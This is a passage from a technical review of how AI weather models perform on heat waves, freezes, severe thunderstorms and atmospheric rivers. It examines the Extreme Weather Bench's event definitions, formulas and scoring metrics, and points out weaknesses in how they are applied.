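Humidity makes heat more dangerous because sweat evaporates slowly in damp air. Air conditioning protects people until the electricity fails. In simulations of a severe heat wave with the power on, *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* estimates 15 deaths per 100,000 people in Detroit, where fewer than 60% of homes have central air conditioning. The estimates are 0.5 in Atlanta and 1.3 in Phoenix, where more than 90% have it. Adding a blackout to the simulations raised deaths substantially in all three cities. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* reports that after a typhoon cut power around Tokyo in 2019, ambulance calls for heat illness doubled and deaths rose by 11% over three days. The outage clearly strengthened the effect of hot weather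 on ambulance calls, but the study did not find that it strengthened the effect on deaths.

Cold kills more people than heat in today's climate, and it also damages infrastructure. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) describes how the February 2021 freeze in Texas burst water pipes and disabled power plants, which led to rolling blackouts.

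Each kind of harm calls for a different forecast quantity, and Extreme Weather Bench (EWB) scores some of them.

| Source of harm | What the forecast must get right | Scored by EWB? |
|---|---|---|
| Nights without relief | The highest overnight minimum | Yes |
| Long spells | The first and last dangerous days | The first day only |
| Humid heat | Temperature and humidity at the same hour | No |
| Power failure | Temperature across the area the grid serves, plus wind and ice | Temperature only |
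| Severe cold | The lowest temperature, its duration, and the wind | The lowest temperature |

### How EWB draws a heat wave

McGovern and colleagues used ERA5 to set the dates and boundaries of each heat wave on their list. They calculated the 85th percentile of temperature at each grid point from 1990 to 2019, separately for each six-hourly time of day and part of the year. They counted a place as being in a heat wave if its temperature stayed above this threshold for at least three consecutive days, allowing gaps of up to 24 hours.

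The box for a heat wave starts around a centre such as Seattle, and each edge moves outward one degree at a time. An edge stops when fewer than half the points along it had three hot days in a row. The errors are calculated over the land inside the finished box, which can include cooler places such as mountains.

The 85th percentile is a low threshold, since about one day in seven exceeded it in the reference period. It mainly determines the size and dates of an event already reported as harmful.

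The same procedure identifies freezes, but the temperature must be below both the local 15th percentile and 0 °C. The 0 °C threshold is more relevant to burst pipes than to human health. A week of 5 °C nights in Delhi, where many people sleep outdoors or in unheated rooms, could kill people but would not count as a freeze.

### The warmest night, and what a day's tolerance forgives

For each event, EWB measures the error in the highest temperature and in the highest daily minimum, or in the lowest temperature for a freeze. If $f_{d,h}$ and $o_{d,h}$ are the forecast and observed temperatures on day $d$ at hour $h$, the error for the warmest night at one place is

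$$\left|\max_d \min_h f_{d,h} - \max_d \min_h o_{d,h}\right|$$

McGovern and colleagues do not penalise a forecast for placing the peak up to 24 hours before or after the observed one, because they want to know whether a model can produce the peak at all and because a strict comparison would penalise a late peak twice.

Suppose the minimum temperatures on five nights are 18, 20, 23, 24 and 21 °C. The table compares three forecasts, and its last column counts the nights that stay at 20 °C or above. *Vulnerability of older adults to heatwaves*, a study of Barcelona, calls these tropical nights. Four of the five actual nights are tropical.

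| Forecast minimums (°C) | Mean absolute error | Error for the warmest night | Tropical nights forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 19, 20, 21, 20 | 1.8 °C | 3 °C | 3 |
| 17, 19, 24, 20, 20 | 1.6 °C | 0 °C | 3 |
| 16, 16, 16, 24, 16 | 3.6 °C | 0 °C | 1 |

The first forecast has a fairly small average error but misses the warmest night by 3 °C. The second has almost the same average error and a perfect score for the warmest night because it predicts 24 °C only one night early, but it is 4 °C too cool on the night that actually reached 24 °C. The third also has a perfect score for the warmest night, although it predicts one hot night in an otherwise mild week.

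Whether a one-day timing error matters depends on the lead time. A hospital can start planning ten days ahead with a forecast that puts the right peak on the wrong day, but the same error one day ahead could leave it short of staff on the night they are needed. EWB allows the same 24-hour margin in both cases. It also treats late and early peaks alike, although a late warning usually does more harm.

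The paper's formula for EWB's third measure, lead time, subtracts the actual start day from the predicted start day. The result shows whether the forecast heat arrives early or late, which is useful, but it doesn't show how much notice a model gives, as lead time should. None of the measures covers when the event ends.

Many AI models also produce values only every six hours, and Pasche and colleagues warn that this can miss daily peaks. The effect varies with longitude. In summer, the standard times include 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. in Seattle, close to the coolest and warmest parts of the day. In Berlin they include 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., on either side of the coolest hour, so even a perfect six-hourly forecast would give too high an overnight low.

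### The Pacific Northwest in June 2021

The heat wave that struck Oregon, Washington and British Columbia in late June 2021 killed more than 1,400 people, many of them in homes without air conditioning. The temperature reached 49.6 °C, breaking Canada's record by 4.6 °C.

In EWB's test of this event, only AIFS, which had trained on data from that month, beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. No AI model beat HRES on the temperature of the warmest night, not even AIFS with its training advantage.

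The AI models may have a general weakness at night. Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat extremes by a smaller margin at night than by day. On calm nights a shallow layer of cool air forms near the ground, which physics-based models have long represented poorly. Wessel's team suggests that AI models inherit some of this problem from the reanalysis they are trained on. That would explain the smaller margin but not why HRES did better than the AI models in 2021, and a single event is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

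Pasche and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet on the same heat wave. In forecasts up to six and a half days ahead, HRES had smaller errors over the region than all three, although it had ranked behind them in the ordinary summer of 2022. More than a week ahead, the AI models' errors grew to as much as three times their 2022 level, and those of HRES grew to twice theirs. HRES did worse than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather once the heat began to ease, and EWB's measures would not capture that error. Pasche's team scored HRES against ECMWF's analysis and the AI models against ERA5, so small differences between HRES and the AI models mean little.

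AIFS also did well on heat waves that occurred after its training period. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested versions of six AI models trained only on data through 2020. The models forecast six heat waves, including this one, ten to fifteen days ahead. AIFS had the lowest error in the affected regions, but its forecasts for Vancouver two weeks ahead underestimated the peak.

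### Too cool, and sometimes too slow to end

EWB's wider results are similar. All the AI models did well on heat waves when judged by RMSE alone, but their results varied considerably by region. All of them beat HRES on the marginal days, when temperatures stayed near normal, so their success on heat waves doesn't come from predicting heat everywhere. However, the marginal days are also scored by RMSE, which favours smooth forecasts.

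In *Turning Up the Heat*, Ennis, Barnes and colleagues (2025) ran GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on 60 American heat waves, 15 from each season, starting each forecast so that the heat arrived on day ten. Both models' forecasts were too cool before and during the events in every season, except that Pangu-Weather tended to warm up too early in winter. During a warm spell in the Northeast in December 2015, GraphCast's forecast was 5–10 °C too cool.

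Both models stayed too warm after winter warm spells ended and after a September 2019 heat wave in the Northwest. Someone deciding when to close a cooling centre or send extra nurses home would want a score for this error.

Ennis and colleagues found smaller errors for heat waves after 2017 than for those in the models' training period. The difference may be due to chance, since each group had only seven or eight events per season, but it gives no sign that the models had memorised past heat waves.

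Averaging explains part of the cool bias, and old training data may explain more. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were too cold almost exclusively when they predicted the hottest temperatures. The middle of their training period was 25 to 30 years before the weather they were forecasting, and extreme heat was rarer then. If the old data is a cause, training on more recent years should help.

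### Low error with few warnings

Decancq and colleagues also measured recall, the share of actual extreme heat that each model forecast. They defined extreme heat as at least two standard deviations above normal for the place, date and hour. AIFS had the highest recall of the AI models, at 17.7% ten days ahead and 11.2% fifteen days ahead, but ECMWF's physics-based model did better. Within the six heat waves, the physics-based model's recall fifteen days ahead was about the same as that of AIFS ten days ahead.

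FuXi and ArchesWeather had the lowest temperature errors over all land, but they correctly predicted less than 10% of the extreme heat at most lead times. A forecast that never predicts extreme heat would be useless for warnings, yet it would be right 95% of the time on this test.

High recall can also be misleading because a model can achieve it by overpredicting extreme heat. The American physics-based model had the highest recall within the heat waves ten days ahead, at about 45%, but worldwide it predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred. ECMWF's model predicted 15–20% too little, so overprediction doesn't explain its lead over AIFS. AIFS predicted extreme heat over an area only about 65% as large as the area that became extremely hot.

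Decancq and colleagues balanced hits against false alarms with the equitable threat score, a version of the critical success index that removes the hits expected by chance. The physics-based models still scored highest, but ECMWF's lead over AIFS shrank. A city that wants an early alert might therefore prefer ECMWF's physics-based model, while an electricity company estimating demand during a heat wave might prefer AIFS because its temperature errors are smaller.

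At these lead times, an ensemble is more useful to either user. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes an AI ensemble with 7,424 members. The ensemble matched the skill of a physics-based ensemble and sampled a wider range of possible heat, without predicting heat waves indiscriminately. An emergency planner could use such an ensemble to ask how much worse a heat wave might get.

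### Severe cold

All the models forecast the lowest temperature poorly at long lead times in EWB's 14 freezes. McGovern and colleagues attribute this to a warm bias or to the limits of predictability. AIFS's forecasts improved sooner than those of the other AI models as the event approached.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI models on two heat waves and two freezes. They measured how fast each model's shortfall grew as the weather became more extreme. In five-day forecasts of the heat waves, the shortfall grew by at most about 0.28 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation the weather departed from normal. In the freezes, it grew by 0.34 to 0.56.

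The difference between heat and cold was largest for AIFS. Its shortfall hardly grew in the Pacific Northwest heat wave, but it grew by 0.44 in both the Texas freeze of February 2021 and the American winter storm of December 2022. Training data can't easily explain this, because that version of AIFS was trained on data up to either 2020 or 2022, which would include none of the three events or all of them. Garg and colleagues suggest that Arctic outbreaks involve sharper temperature contrasts and are less well represented in ERA5. They used one forecast start per event and selected grid points by the observed extreme, so the comparison between heat and cold is more informative than the size of any one shortfall.

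A model can forecast temperatures that are too warm during a freeze and still be the best available. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted the Texas freeze substantially better than HRES at many lead times.

Pasche's team scored wind chill as well as temperature. With temperature $T$ in °C and wind speed $v$ in km/h, wind chill is

$$T_{wc} = 13.12 + 0.6215\,T - 11.37\,v^{0.16} + 0.3965\,T\,v^{0.16}$$

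At −10 °C, a wind of 5 km/h gives a wind chill of −13 °C, and a wind of 30 km/h gives −20 °C. The wind chill formula applies only at temperatures below 10 °C and wind speeds above 4.8 km/h. Some forecasts for the most dangerous days in Texas were so warm or so calm that wind chill was undefined. Pasche and colleagues applied the formula anyway to make their charts clearer. A benchmark that skipped undefined values would leave some of the worst forecasts out of its average. Near College Station, Texas, FourCastNet's long-range forecasts of the lowest wind chill were sometimes wrong by more than 40 °C.

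### What temperature leaves out

McGovern and colleagues left humidity out of EWB because, they say, AI models don't currently predict it near the ground. That was true of the models Pasche and colleagues ran on the humid heat wave in India and Bangladesh in April 2023. The researchers had to calculate the heat index, a "feels like" value that combines temperature and humidity, using humidity at the 1000-hectopascal pressure level, usually about 100 metres up. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the index more than HRES did over Bangladesh, where the danger was greatest. Both AI models forecast air that was too dry there, particularly Pangu-Weather.

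*OMG-HD* (2024), which introduced an AI model that forecasts directly from observations, compared heat index forecasts with station readings near Chicago on 24 August 2023. Ten hours ahead, every model except the paper's own missed the rise in the index, mostly because they forecast too little humidity. The developers chose this case to show their model's strengths, but it also illustrates that a forecast can be reasonable on temperature and still miss dangerous heat.

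The heat index assumes shade and a light wind. Two other measures add wind and radiation. Wet-bulb globe temperature, common in workplaces, sport and the armed forces, is a weighted sum of three thermometer readings:

$$\text{WBGT} = 0.7\,T_{nw} + 0.2\,T_g + 0.1\,T_a$$

$T_{nw}$ comes from a thermometer wrapped in a wet wick, $T_g$ from a thermometer inside a black globe in the sun, and $T_a$ from an ordinary thermometer in the shade. A humid 32 °C day with a wet-bulb reading of 28 °C and a globe reading of 45 °C scores 31.8 °C. A dry 40 °C day with readings of 23 °C and 53 °C scores 30.7 °C. A builder would be at more risk on the cooler day, but a metric based only on air temperature would rank the hotter day as worse.

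The Universal Thermal Climate Index (UTCI) uses air temperature, humidity, wind and radiant heat as inputs to a model of the human body and its clothing. It covers cold as well as heat, so it suits public warnings better than wet-bulb globe temperature. Wang and colleagues used it to select the heat and cold events in ExtremePhysBench, so their catalogue can include humid spells that temperature alone would miss. They then scored forecasts of the atmosphere's structure during those events, not forecasts of the UTCI.

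The body model is slow and proprietary, so nearly everyone calculates UTCI with a polynomial that approximates it. In *A neural network-based Universal Thermal Climate Index for reliable global thermal-stress classification*, Pastine, Klöwer and colleagues (2026) found that the polynomial has a typical error of 2.78 °C, mostly because it fails in strong winds. It also responds little to humidity at high temperatures. Their neural network reduced the error to 0.36 °C. For Rome in the summer of 2003, the network classified 35 days as having very strong heat stress, compared with 15 under the polynomial. The independent test data contained only 15 cases of very strong heat stress and none of extreme heat stress, so the network's accuracy in the worst heat is less certain than its overall accuracy.

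A benchmark that counted dangerous days with UTCI would therefore need to specify the formula as well as the threshold. ExtremePhysBench selects its events from a dataset that uses the polynomial approximation of UTCI. Its thresholds are local percentiles, so any constant error cancels out, but the benchmark may still miss some humid heat.

Newer models make such scores more practical. AIFS predicts the dew point near the ground, which gives the humidity, and Moldovan and colleagues report that its sunlight forecasts are about a day ahead of the physics-based model's in skill. Few weather stations measure radiant heat, so a UTCI score would still depend partly on reanalysis. The heat index needs only temperature and humidity, which many stations record, so EWB could score it for models that predict both.

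## Severe thunderstorms, hail and tornadoes

A grid cell in a global AI model is almost 30 km across, while a tornado is rarely more than a few hundred metres wide and many hailstorms would fit inside a single cell. The model's output contains no tornadoes, so testers cannot check whether it put one in the right town. Instead, they usually score its predictions of the conditions in which severe storms tend to form.

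In *Lightning-Fast Thunderstorm Warnings* (2024), Feldmann, Beucler and colleagues took this approach with AI models, scoring the patterns of unstable air and changing winds that precede storms. Their study covered only a few cases, and McGovern and colleagues knew of no test on large outbreaks before their own. Extreme Weather Bench (EWB) includes 115 outbreak days, while the ExtremePhysBench catalogue of Wang and colleagues leaves out severe thunderstorms. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments*, published in November 2026, also tests the conditions that favor tornadoes rather than the tornadoes themselves.

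### Storm energy multiplied by wind shear

A thunderstorm grows when warm, humid air starts to rise and stays warmer, and so lighter, than the air around it. Convective available potential energy (CAPE) measures how much energy the rising air can gain:

$$\text{CAPE} = g\int_{z_1}^{z_2} \frac{T_{\text{rising}} - T_{\text{around}}}{T_{\text{around}}}\,dz$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, the rising air is warmer than its surroundings between heights $z_1$ and $z_2$, and both temperatures include a small adjustment for humidity. EWB uses mixed-layer CAPE, which assumes the rising air starts with the average temperature and humidity of a layer near the ground.

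Energy alone usually gives a short storm, because the rain falls back through the rising air and chokes it. If the wind changes strongly with height, the storm tilts, the rain falls to one side, and the storm can last for hours and begin to rotate. EWB measures this wind shear as the difference between the wind at the surface and the wind at 500 hectopascals, then multiplies the two quantities:

$$\text{CBSS} = \text{CAPE} \times \left|\mathbf{v}_{500} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{surface}}\right|$$

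The product is the Craven-Brooks Significant Severe parameter (CBSS), published in 2004. McGovern and colleagues treat a place as at risk when its CBSS reaches 15,000 m³/s³. Extreme Weather Bench's guide to writing custom scores, *BYOM (Bring Your Own Metrics)*, uses 20,000 in an example, so copying the example gives a smaller risk area than the paper's.

When two ingredients are multiplied, a large value of one can make up for a small value of the other, as in these invented but realistic cases.

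| Weather | CAPE (J/kg) | Shear (m/s) | CBSS | At risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring outbreak on the Great Plains | 2,000 | 25 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Humid summer afternoon with light winds | 3,000 | 5 | 15,000 | Yes |
| Winter storm in the American Southeast | 400 | 30 | 12,000 | No |

Summer days like the second case produce many thunderstorms but few tornadoes. Winter storms like the third case can produce tornadoes, sometimes at night, but a model would get no credit for forecasting that case perfectly.

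Errors in CAPE and shear also multiply, so if a model's CAPE is 20% too low and its shear 10% too low, a true value of 20,000 becomes 14,400 and the risk area disappears. Such errors are common in physics-based models too. *Improving Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026) reports that the main American global model and its ensemble tend to underestimate CAPE in summer. If every model is held to the same threshold, one that places the storm conditions correctly but slightly underestimates their strength can score worse than one that places them badly. EWB's software lets users set the forecast threshold separately from the one for the observations. A tester could therefore choose each model's threshold so that all the models flag the same total area over a long period, then compare only where the areas fall.

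Calculating CAPE also requires temperature and humidity through the full depth of the storm. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS predict these at 13 pressure levels, only three of them in the lowest 1.5 km, where humidity matters most. The free sample of forecasts that McGovern's team released is enough to repeat the heat, cold and cyclone tests, but repeating the thunderstorm test requires the full archive.

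### From scattered reports to an area

To compare a forecast region with reports of individual tornadoes and hailstones, EWB turns the reports into a "practically perfect hindcast", an estimate of the risk map a forecaster would have drawn had they known in advance where the reports would come from. *Practically Perfect Hindcasts of Severe Convective Storms* (Gensini, Haberlie and Marsh, 2020) used the method to map how often different parts of the United States face severe storms, with probability levels that match those of NOAA's Storm Prediction Center.

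The method spreads each report over its surroundings with a bell-shaped curve and adds up the results. For a point at distance $d_j$ from report $j$,

$$P = \sum_j \frac{w}{2\pi(\sigma/\Delta)^2}\, e^{-d_j^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the curve, $\Delta$ is the size of a grid box and $w$ is the weight of a report. American practice has long used boxes of 80 km, a width of 120 km and a weight of 1, which gives a value of 0.07 at the site of a single report.

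McGovern and colleagues give every tornado and hail report a weight of 10 because people in some countries report far fewer storms than Americans do. An Australian day needs only two reports to enter the benchmark. With the usual settings, two reports could never produce a value above 0.14, so the day would have no observed area at 0.301, the threshold the team uses for the critical success index (CSI). With a weight of 10, a single report produces a peak value of 0.71, and values exceed the threshold everywhere within about 157 km. But the weight is the same in every country, so it enlarges the American areas too and does not correct the difference in reporting. With this weight, a value of 0.3 also no longer means a 30% chance of severe weather.

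The paper's appendix gives a different hindcast threshold for the false alarm ratio, 0.01, without explaining why. For the single report, lowering the threshold from 0.301 to 0.01 increases the radius from 157 km to 350 km and makes the area five times as large.

Suppose a model flags 120 grid cells on an outbreak day. At the higher threshold, the observed area covers 80 cells, of which the model flagged 60. At the lower threshold, the observed area covers 300 cells, of which the model flagged 105.

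| Hindcast threshold | Observed area | Overlap | CSI | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.301 | 80 | 60 | 60/140 = 0.43 | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 105 | 105/315 = 0.33 | 15/120 = 0.13 |

A tester who followed the appendix would publish a CSI of 0.43 and a false alarm ratio of 0.13, which come from different rows. Forecasters often calculate the hit rate from these two scores, and here they would conclude that the model caught 46% of the observed area. It actually caught 75% of the smaller area and 35% of the larger one. The mismatch is the same for every model, so it doesn't obviously favour any of them, but the false alarm ratios will look much better than they would against the area used for the CSI.

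### Counting reports and early signals

EWB also counts, without smoothing, how many reports fall inside and outside the area the model flagged. It leaves false alarms out of this count because the absence of a report doesn't prove that nothing happened. A model that flagged half of North America every day would therefore score very well, so the count means little without the false alarm ratio.

That ratio, however, depends on the assumption that no report means no storm, which the team avoided when counting reports. Smoothing fills small gaps between reports but can't fill in a storm that nobody reported.

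The last measure, early signal, is the longest lead time at which the model flags at least half of the observed area. If the area has 80 cells and the model flags 20 of them seven days ahead and 45 five days ahead, the signal comes at five days. The signal would still come at five days if the next day's forecast dropped most of the area, though a forecaster who saw that change might well stop preparing. A model can also get an earlier signal by flagging too large an area.

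### What the AI models got right

Overall, the AI models beat HRES on both CSI and false alarm ratio in the outbreaks that McGovern's team tested. Most did no better than HRES on early signal at the longer lead times, though the differences were fairly small. The AI models also caught and missed about as many reports as HRES in both North America and Australia.

Smoothness may explain part of the AI models' advantage. The hindcast is smooth by construction, and AI forecasts usually contain less fine detail than HRES forecasts. If HRES predicts a patchy risk area with gaps where earlier storms have used up the energy, each gap inside the hindcast area lowers the HRES CSI, even if the gap is realistic. Smoothing the HRES field to the same degree before applying the threshold would show how much of the lead remains.

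The paper's maps of 72-hour forecasts for two outbreaks show failures that don't show up in the average scores. In the North American case, the AI models agreed closely but extended the risk too far south, and both they and HRES missed the Canadian part of the outbreak. In the Australian case, only HRES covered the whole southern part, so a forecaster there would have preferred it that day, regardless of the models' average CSI.

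The AI models generally predicted too much risk on marginal days, the quieter days that EWB includes to detect overprediction. Their false alarm ratios were still good on outbreak days, when a large flagged area can lie mostly inside a large observed one. Marginal days have so few reports that almost any flagged area is a false alarm.

McGovern and colleagues want models to show some risk on marginal days, but less than on outbreak days. A single threshold is poorly suited to testing this. If a model predicts a CBSS of 16,000 across the Midwest on a marginal day and 50,000 on an outbreak day, it distinguishes the two very well, but a threshold below 16,000 flags the same area on both. Scoring several thresholds would reveal the difference. EWB has no marginal days for Australia, so its results can't show whether the AI models over-predict there too.

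### Conditions without storms

CAPE is potential energy, and the air needs an upward push to release it. A layer of warm air a kilometre or two up can act as a lid that keeps the humid air below from rising, so a day with very high CAPE and strong shear can pass without a storm. The next day may have almost the same values, but with a cold front that breaks the lid and sets off storms. If CAPE and shear alone are used to predict storms, a model that forecasts both perfectly on both days will still be charged with a false alarm on the first.

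Some of the over-prediction on marginal days may therefore come from the parameter rather than the AI models. A tester could check this by calculating CBSS from ERA5 on the same days and scoring it as if it were a forecast. The models were right about the conditions if ERA5 also exceeds 15,000 over much of the Midwest, and wrong if it doesn't. The same calculation on outbreak days would show roughly how high a CSI a perfect forecast of CBSS can reach, and the gap between the AI models and HRES could then be compared with that limit.

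Requiring the model to predict rain in the same place would remove some of the false alarms. But Pangu-Weather doesn't predict rain, so EWB could not apply that condition to every model it tests.

### Who reports a storm, and which storms count

Suppose two identical hailstorms occur, one over the suburbs of Dallas, where 60 people report it, and one over ranchland, where one person does. A model that flags only the suburbs captures 60 of the 61 reports, or 98%, while a model that flags only the ranchland captures 2%. The hindcast has the same bias toward populated areas if each report adds to the total, although smoothing weakens the bias.

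Counting storm reports gives more weight to storms over populated areas. This is reasonable for some users, because a storm over a suburb does more harm than one over open land. But the number of reports is a poor measure of harm, because it also depends on how many trained spotters live nearby, whether the storm came at night, and how actively researchers look for damage afterwards. A population map would be a better basis for a metric meant to reflect exposure.

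Reporting also differs so much between countries that McGovern and colleagues warn against comparing counts of reports caught in North America with those in Australia. A day that affected only Canada needed at least ten hail reports and one tornado report to enter the benchmark, far more than a day in Australia needed. Comparing models within one country is safer, but missing reports can still change the ranking, because a model that correctly flags an unreported storm is given a false alarm while a model that misses it is not penalized.

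Leaving out wind reports is harder to defend in an impact-based benchmark. The team excludes them because storm winds often strike downwind of the area with high CBSS, after a line of storms has travelled away from where it formed. Other damaging winds come from a single collapsing storm. CBSS is therefore a poor guide to where wind damage will occur, but excluding the reports means that damage goes uncounted because of the parameter's limits. The team did use wind reports to choose American outbreak days, so a day could enter the benchmark largely because of its wind damage and then be scored on a few hail reports.

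The rule for choosing marginal days sets no limit on wind reports. A long line of storms that blew down trees and power lines across Iowa could count as a quiet day, and a model that correctly predicted danger would lose points. Meteorologists call the largest of these windstorms derechos. Extreme Weather Bench's *Planned Event Types* lists several, including a deadly one that crossed New York and New England in October 2020, but the benchmark doesn't score them yet. Until it does, researchers could remove marginal days with many wind reports and check whether the AI models still over-predict.

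### Learning the link between weather and reports

Researchers can post-process the forecast by training a second model to turn it into a probability of severe weather, instead of relying on a fixed formula. The second model learns which combinations of energy, shear, humidity, place and season led to hail or tornadoes by comparing past forecasts with the reports that followed. It can learn that 400 J/kg of energy is dangerous in a windy winter storm, or that when a particular model forecasts 1,500 J/kg, the actual value is usually 2,000.

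*A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. White and Hill's *Severe weather forecasts from artificial intelligence weather prediction models* (2026) and Hua, Sobash and colleagues' *Improving medium-range severe weather prediction through transformer postprocessing of AI weather forecasts* (2026) both post-process AI forecasts. The latter uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

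These probabilities are more useful to an emergency manager than a CBSS map, but a good result depends on both the weather model and the post-processing. The CAPE study mentioned above shows how much post-processing can contribute. Its AI model post-processed a CAPE forecast from the American global model, and the resulting ensemble was significantly better, six hours ahead, than both that forecast and the American ensemble.

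A tester can separate the weather model's contribution from that of the post-processing by applying each post-processing method to each model's forecasts, retraining the method on that model's own past forecasts. Suppose an AI model has a skill score of 0.20 with a new method and 0.13 with an old one, while a physics-based model has 0.19 with the new method and 0.12 with the old one, where higher is better. Nearly all of the 0.08 difference between the AI model with the new method and the physics-based model with the old one then comes from the post-processing.

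McGovern and colleagues deliberately left this step out of EWB, which makes its results easier to attribute to the weather models. But EWB therefore penalises errors that any competent user would correct, such as CAPE that is always 20% too low. For a weather service that post-processes its forecasts, a steady bias like this matters much less than a failure to distinguish dangerous days from ordinary ones.

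Post-processing also inherits the bias in the reports. A method that learns from American reports may learn that hail is rare over sparsely populated areas, when in fact it often goes unreported there. Scores based on the same kind of reports would reward this mistake. A separate method for Australia would be hard to train because there are few reports there.

### Finer grids

AI models with a grid of about 3 km, the scale that *HR-Extreme* covers, can show individual storms. Testers can compare the predicted storms with radar and check whether the model produced a long line or a few separate rotating storms, which bring different dangers. To avoid the double penalty, they need scores that allow for small displacements. One common method compares the predicted and observed shares of grid cells with a storm within a set distance of each point, and repeats this for larger distances to find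 the scale at which the forecast becomes useful.

Even a 3 km grid is far too coarse to resolve a tornado, so forecasters use the rotation of the predicted storm as a stand-in. For hail, they often need another quantity, such as the amount of ice in the cloud. These measures also need thresholds, and the best threshold can differ between summer and winter. They are still more closely tied to the hazard than CBSS, because they require the model to form a storm.

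Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2021) studied an ensemble of physics-based, storm-scale forecasts for the next few hours. They concluded that such forecasts need post-processing to be as useful as possible, even though the ensemble predicts the storms directly. Anyone comparing storm-scale AI models would therefore have to apply the same post-processing method to every model before attributing a better tornado forecast to the model itself.

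## Atmospheric rivers and the rain they bring

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air that carries water vapour from lower to higher latitudes, usually along the cold front of a storm outside the tropics. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (Rouzegari, Afzali Gorooh and colleagues, 2026) gives typical dimensions of about 2,000 km long, 400 to 800 km wide and up to 3 km deep. A global AI model's grid is too coarse to resolve a hailstorm but fine enough to resolve a band of this size, so testers can score the forecast atmospheric river directly.

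The vapour causes flooding only once it falls as rain. When the band reaches a mountainous coast, the wind pushes the moist air up the slopes, where it cools and drops its water as rain or snow. If the band stalls, the same valleys can get heavy rain for days. Storm Dennis brought an atmospheric river to Britain in February 2020. *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?* (Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK had its third-highest daily rainfall on record, more than 600 flood alerts and at least 1,500 flooded properties.

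Atmospheric rivers also fill reservoirs. NOAA estimates that they bring up to half of the rain and snow that supply the US West Coast with water. Before a storm, the operator of a nearly full reservoir has to choose between releasing water to make room for the flood and keeping it for the summer. The right choice depends on how much rain will fall upstream.

### Measuring the flow of vapour

Forecasters measure the strength of an atmospheric river by its integrated vapour transport (IVT), which combines humidity and wind through the depth of the atmosphere:

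$$\text{IVT} = \frac{1}{g}\sqrt{\left(\int_{p_t}^{p_s} q\,u\,dp\right)^2 + \left(\int_{p_t}^{p_s} q\,v\,dp\right)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the mass of vapour in each kilogram of air, $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $p$ is pressure. Extreme Weather Bench (EWB) adds up the transport from the surface, at pressure $p_s$, to the 200-hectopascal level $p_t$, about 12 km up. The result is how many kilograms of vapour cross each metre of a line drawn across the flow every second.

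Suppose air with 8 grams of vapour per kilogram moves at 20 m/s through a layer 300 hectopascals deep, roughly the lowest 3 km. It transports 0.008 × 20 × 30,000 / 9.8, or about 490 kg of vapour per metre per second. An atmospheric river 500 km wide with that average transport carries about 245,000 tonnes of water a second, comparable to the flow of the Amazon. Errors in humidity and wind multiply, so a forecast that is 10% too low in both gives a transport of about 397 kg per metre per second, which is 19% too low.

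The danger from an atmospheric river depends on its duration as well as its peak transport, because a river that stays longer drops more rain on ground that is already wet. Forecasters on the US West Coast therefore use a scale from 1 to 5 that starts from the peak transport at a place, adds a level if the river lasts more than 48 hours and subtracts one if it lasts less than 24. *A regional high resolution AI weather model* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve rivers that affected the San Francisco area. One in December 2021 peaked at 500 kg per metre per second but lasted about three days and rated 3. Another, in January 2023, peaked at 817 but passed in about a day and rated 2. EWB has no metric for how long a river stays, so it would not show whether a model predicted this difference in duration.

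### How Extreme Weather Bench finds and scores a river

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an atmospheric river. McGovern and colleagues took their candidates from their usual sources and a database at the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes in California, then wrote a program that applies the same rules to ERA5 and the forecasts.

The program keeps grid cells where the transport is at least 400 kg per metre per second, if they lie within eight cells of a place where the transport rises sharply above its surroundings. It discards connected areas of fewer than 500 cells. At 40° latitude, 500 cells cover about 300,000 km², roughly the size of Italy. A latitude filter removes features near the equator, which could be tropical cyclones. The benchmark includes only atmospheric rivers that reached land.

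As with thunderstorms, a fixed threshold can turn a small error in an atmospheric river's strength into a complete miss. This matters especially for AI models. *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models* (Swenson, Moore and Mahoney, 2026) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather make winter rivers over the North Pacific slightly too weak and too small.

EWB scores the part of the river over land in three ways. The first is the overlap between the forecast and observed areas, measured by the critical success index (CSI). If the forecast brings a straight band 500 km wide ashore 100 km too far north, the two areas share 400 km of the 600 km of coast they cover together, for a CSI of 0.67. With an error of 250 km, the CSI falls to 0.33.

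The second metric is the distance between the centres of the two areas. The paper's formula calculates it in degrees:

$$D = \sqrt{(f_{\text{lat}} - o_{\text{lat}})^2 + (f_{\text{lon}} - o_{\text{lon}})^2}$$

McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distances in degrees can distort them over large areas, but say that the distortion applies equally to all models. That is true only if the models miss in the same direction, because degrees of longitude get shorter toward the poles. At 50°N, near Vancouver, a forecast 3° too far north is off by 334 km, while one 4° too far east is off by 286 km but gets the worse score. EWB already uses true distances for tropical cyclones, so the fix would be easy.

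The third metric is lead time, meaning how far ahead a model predicts the river's arrival over land.

### Results by region

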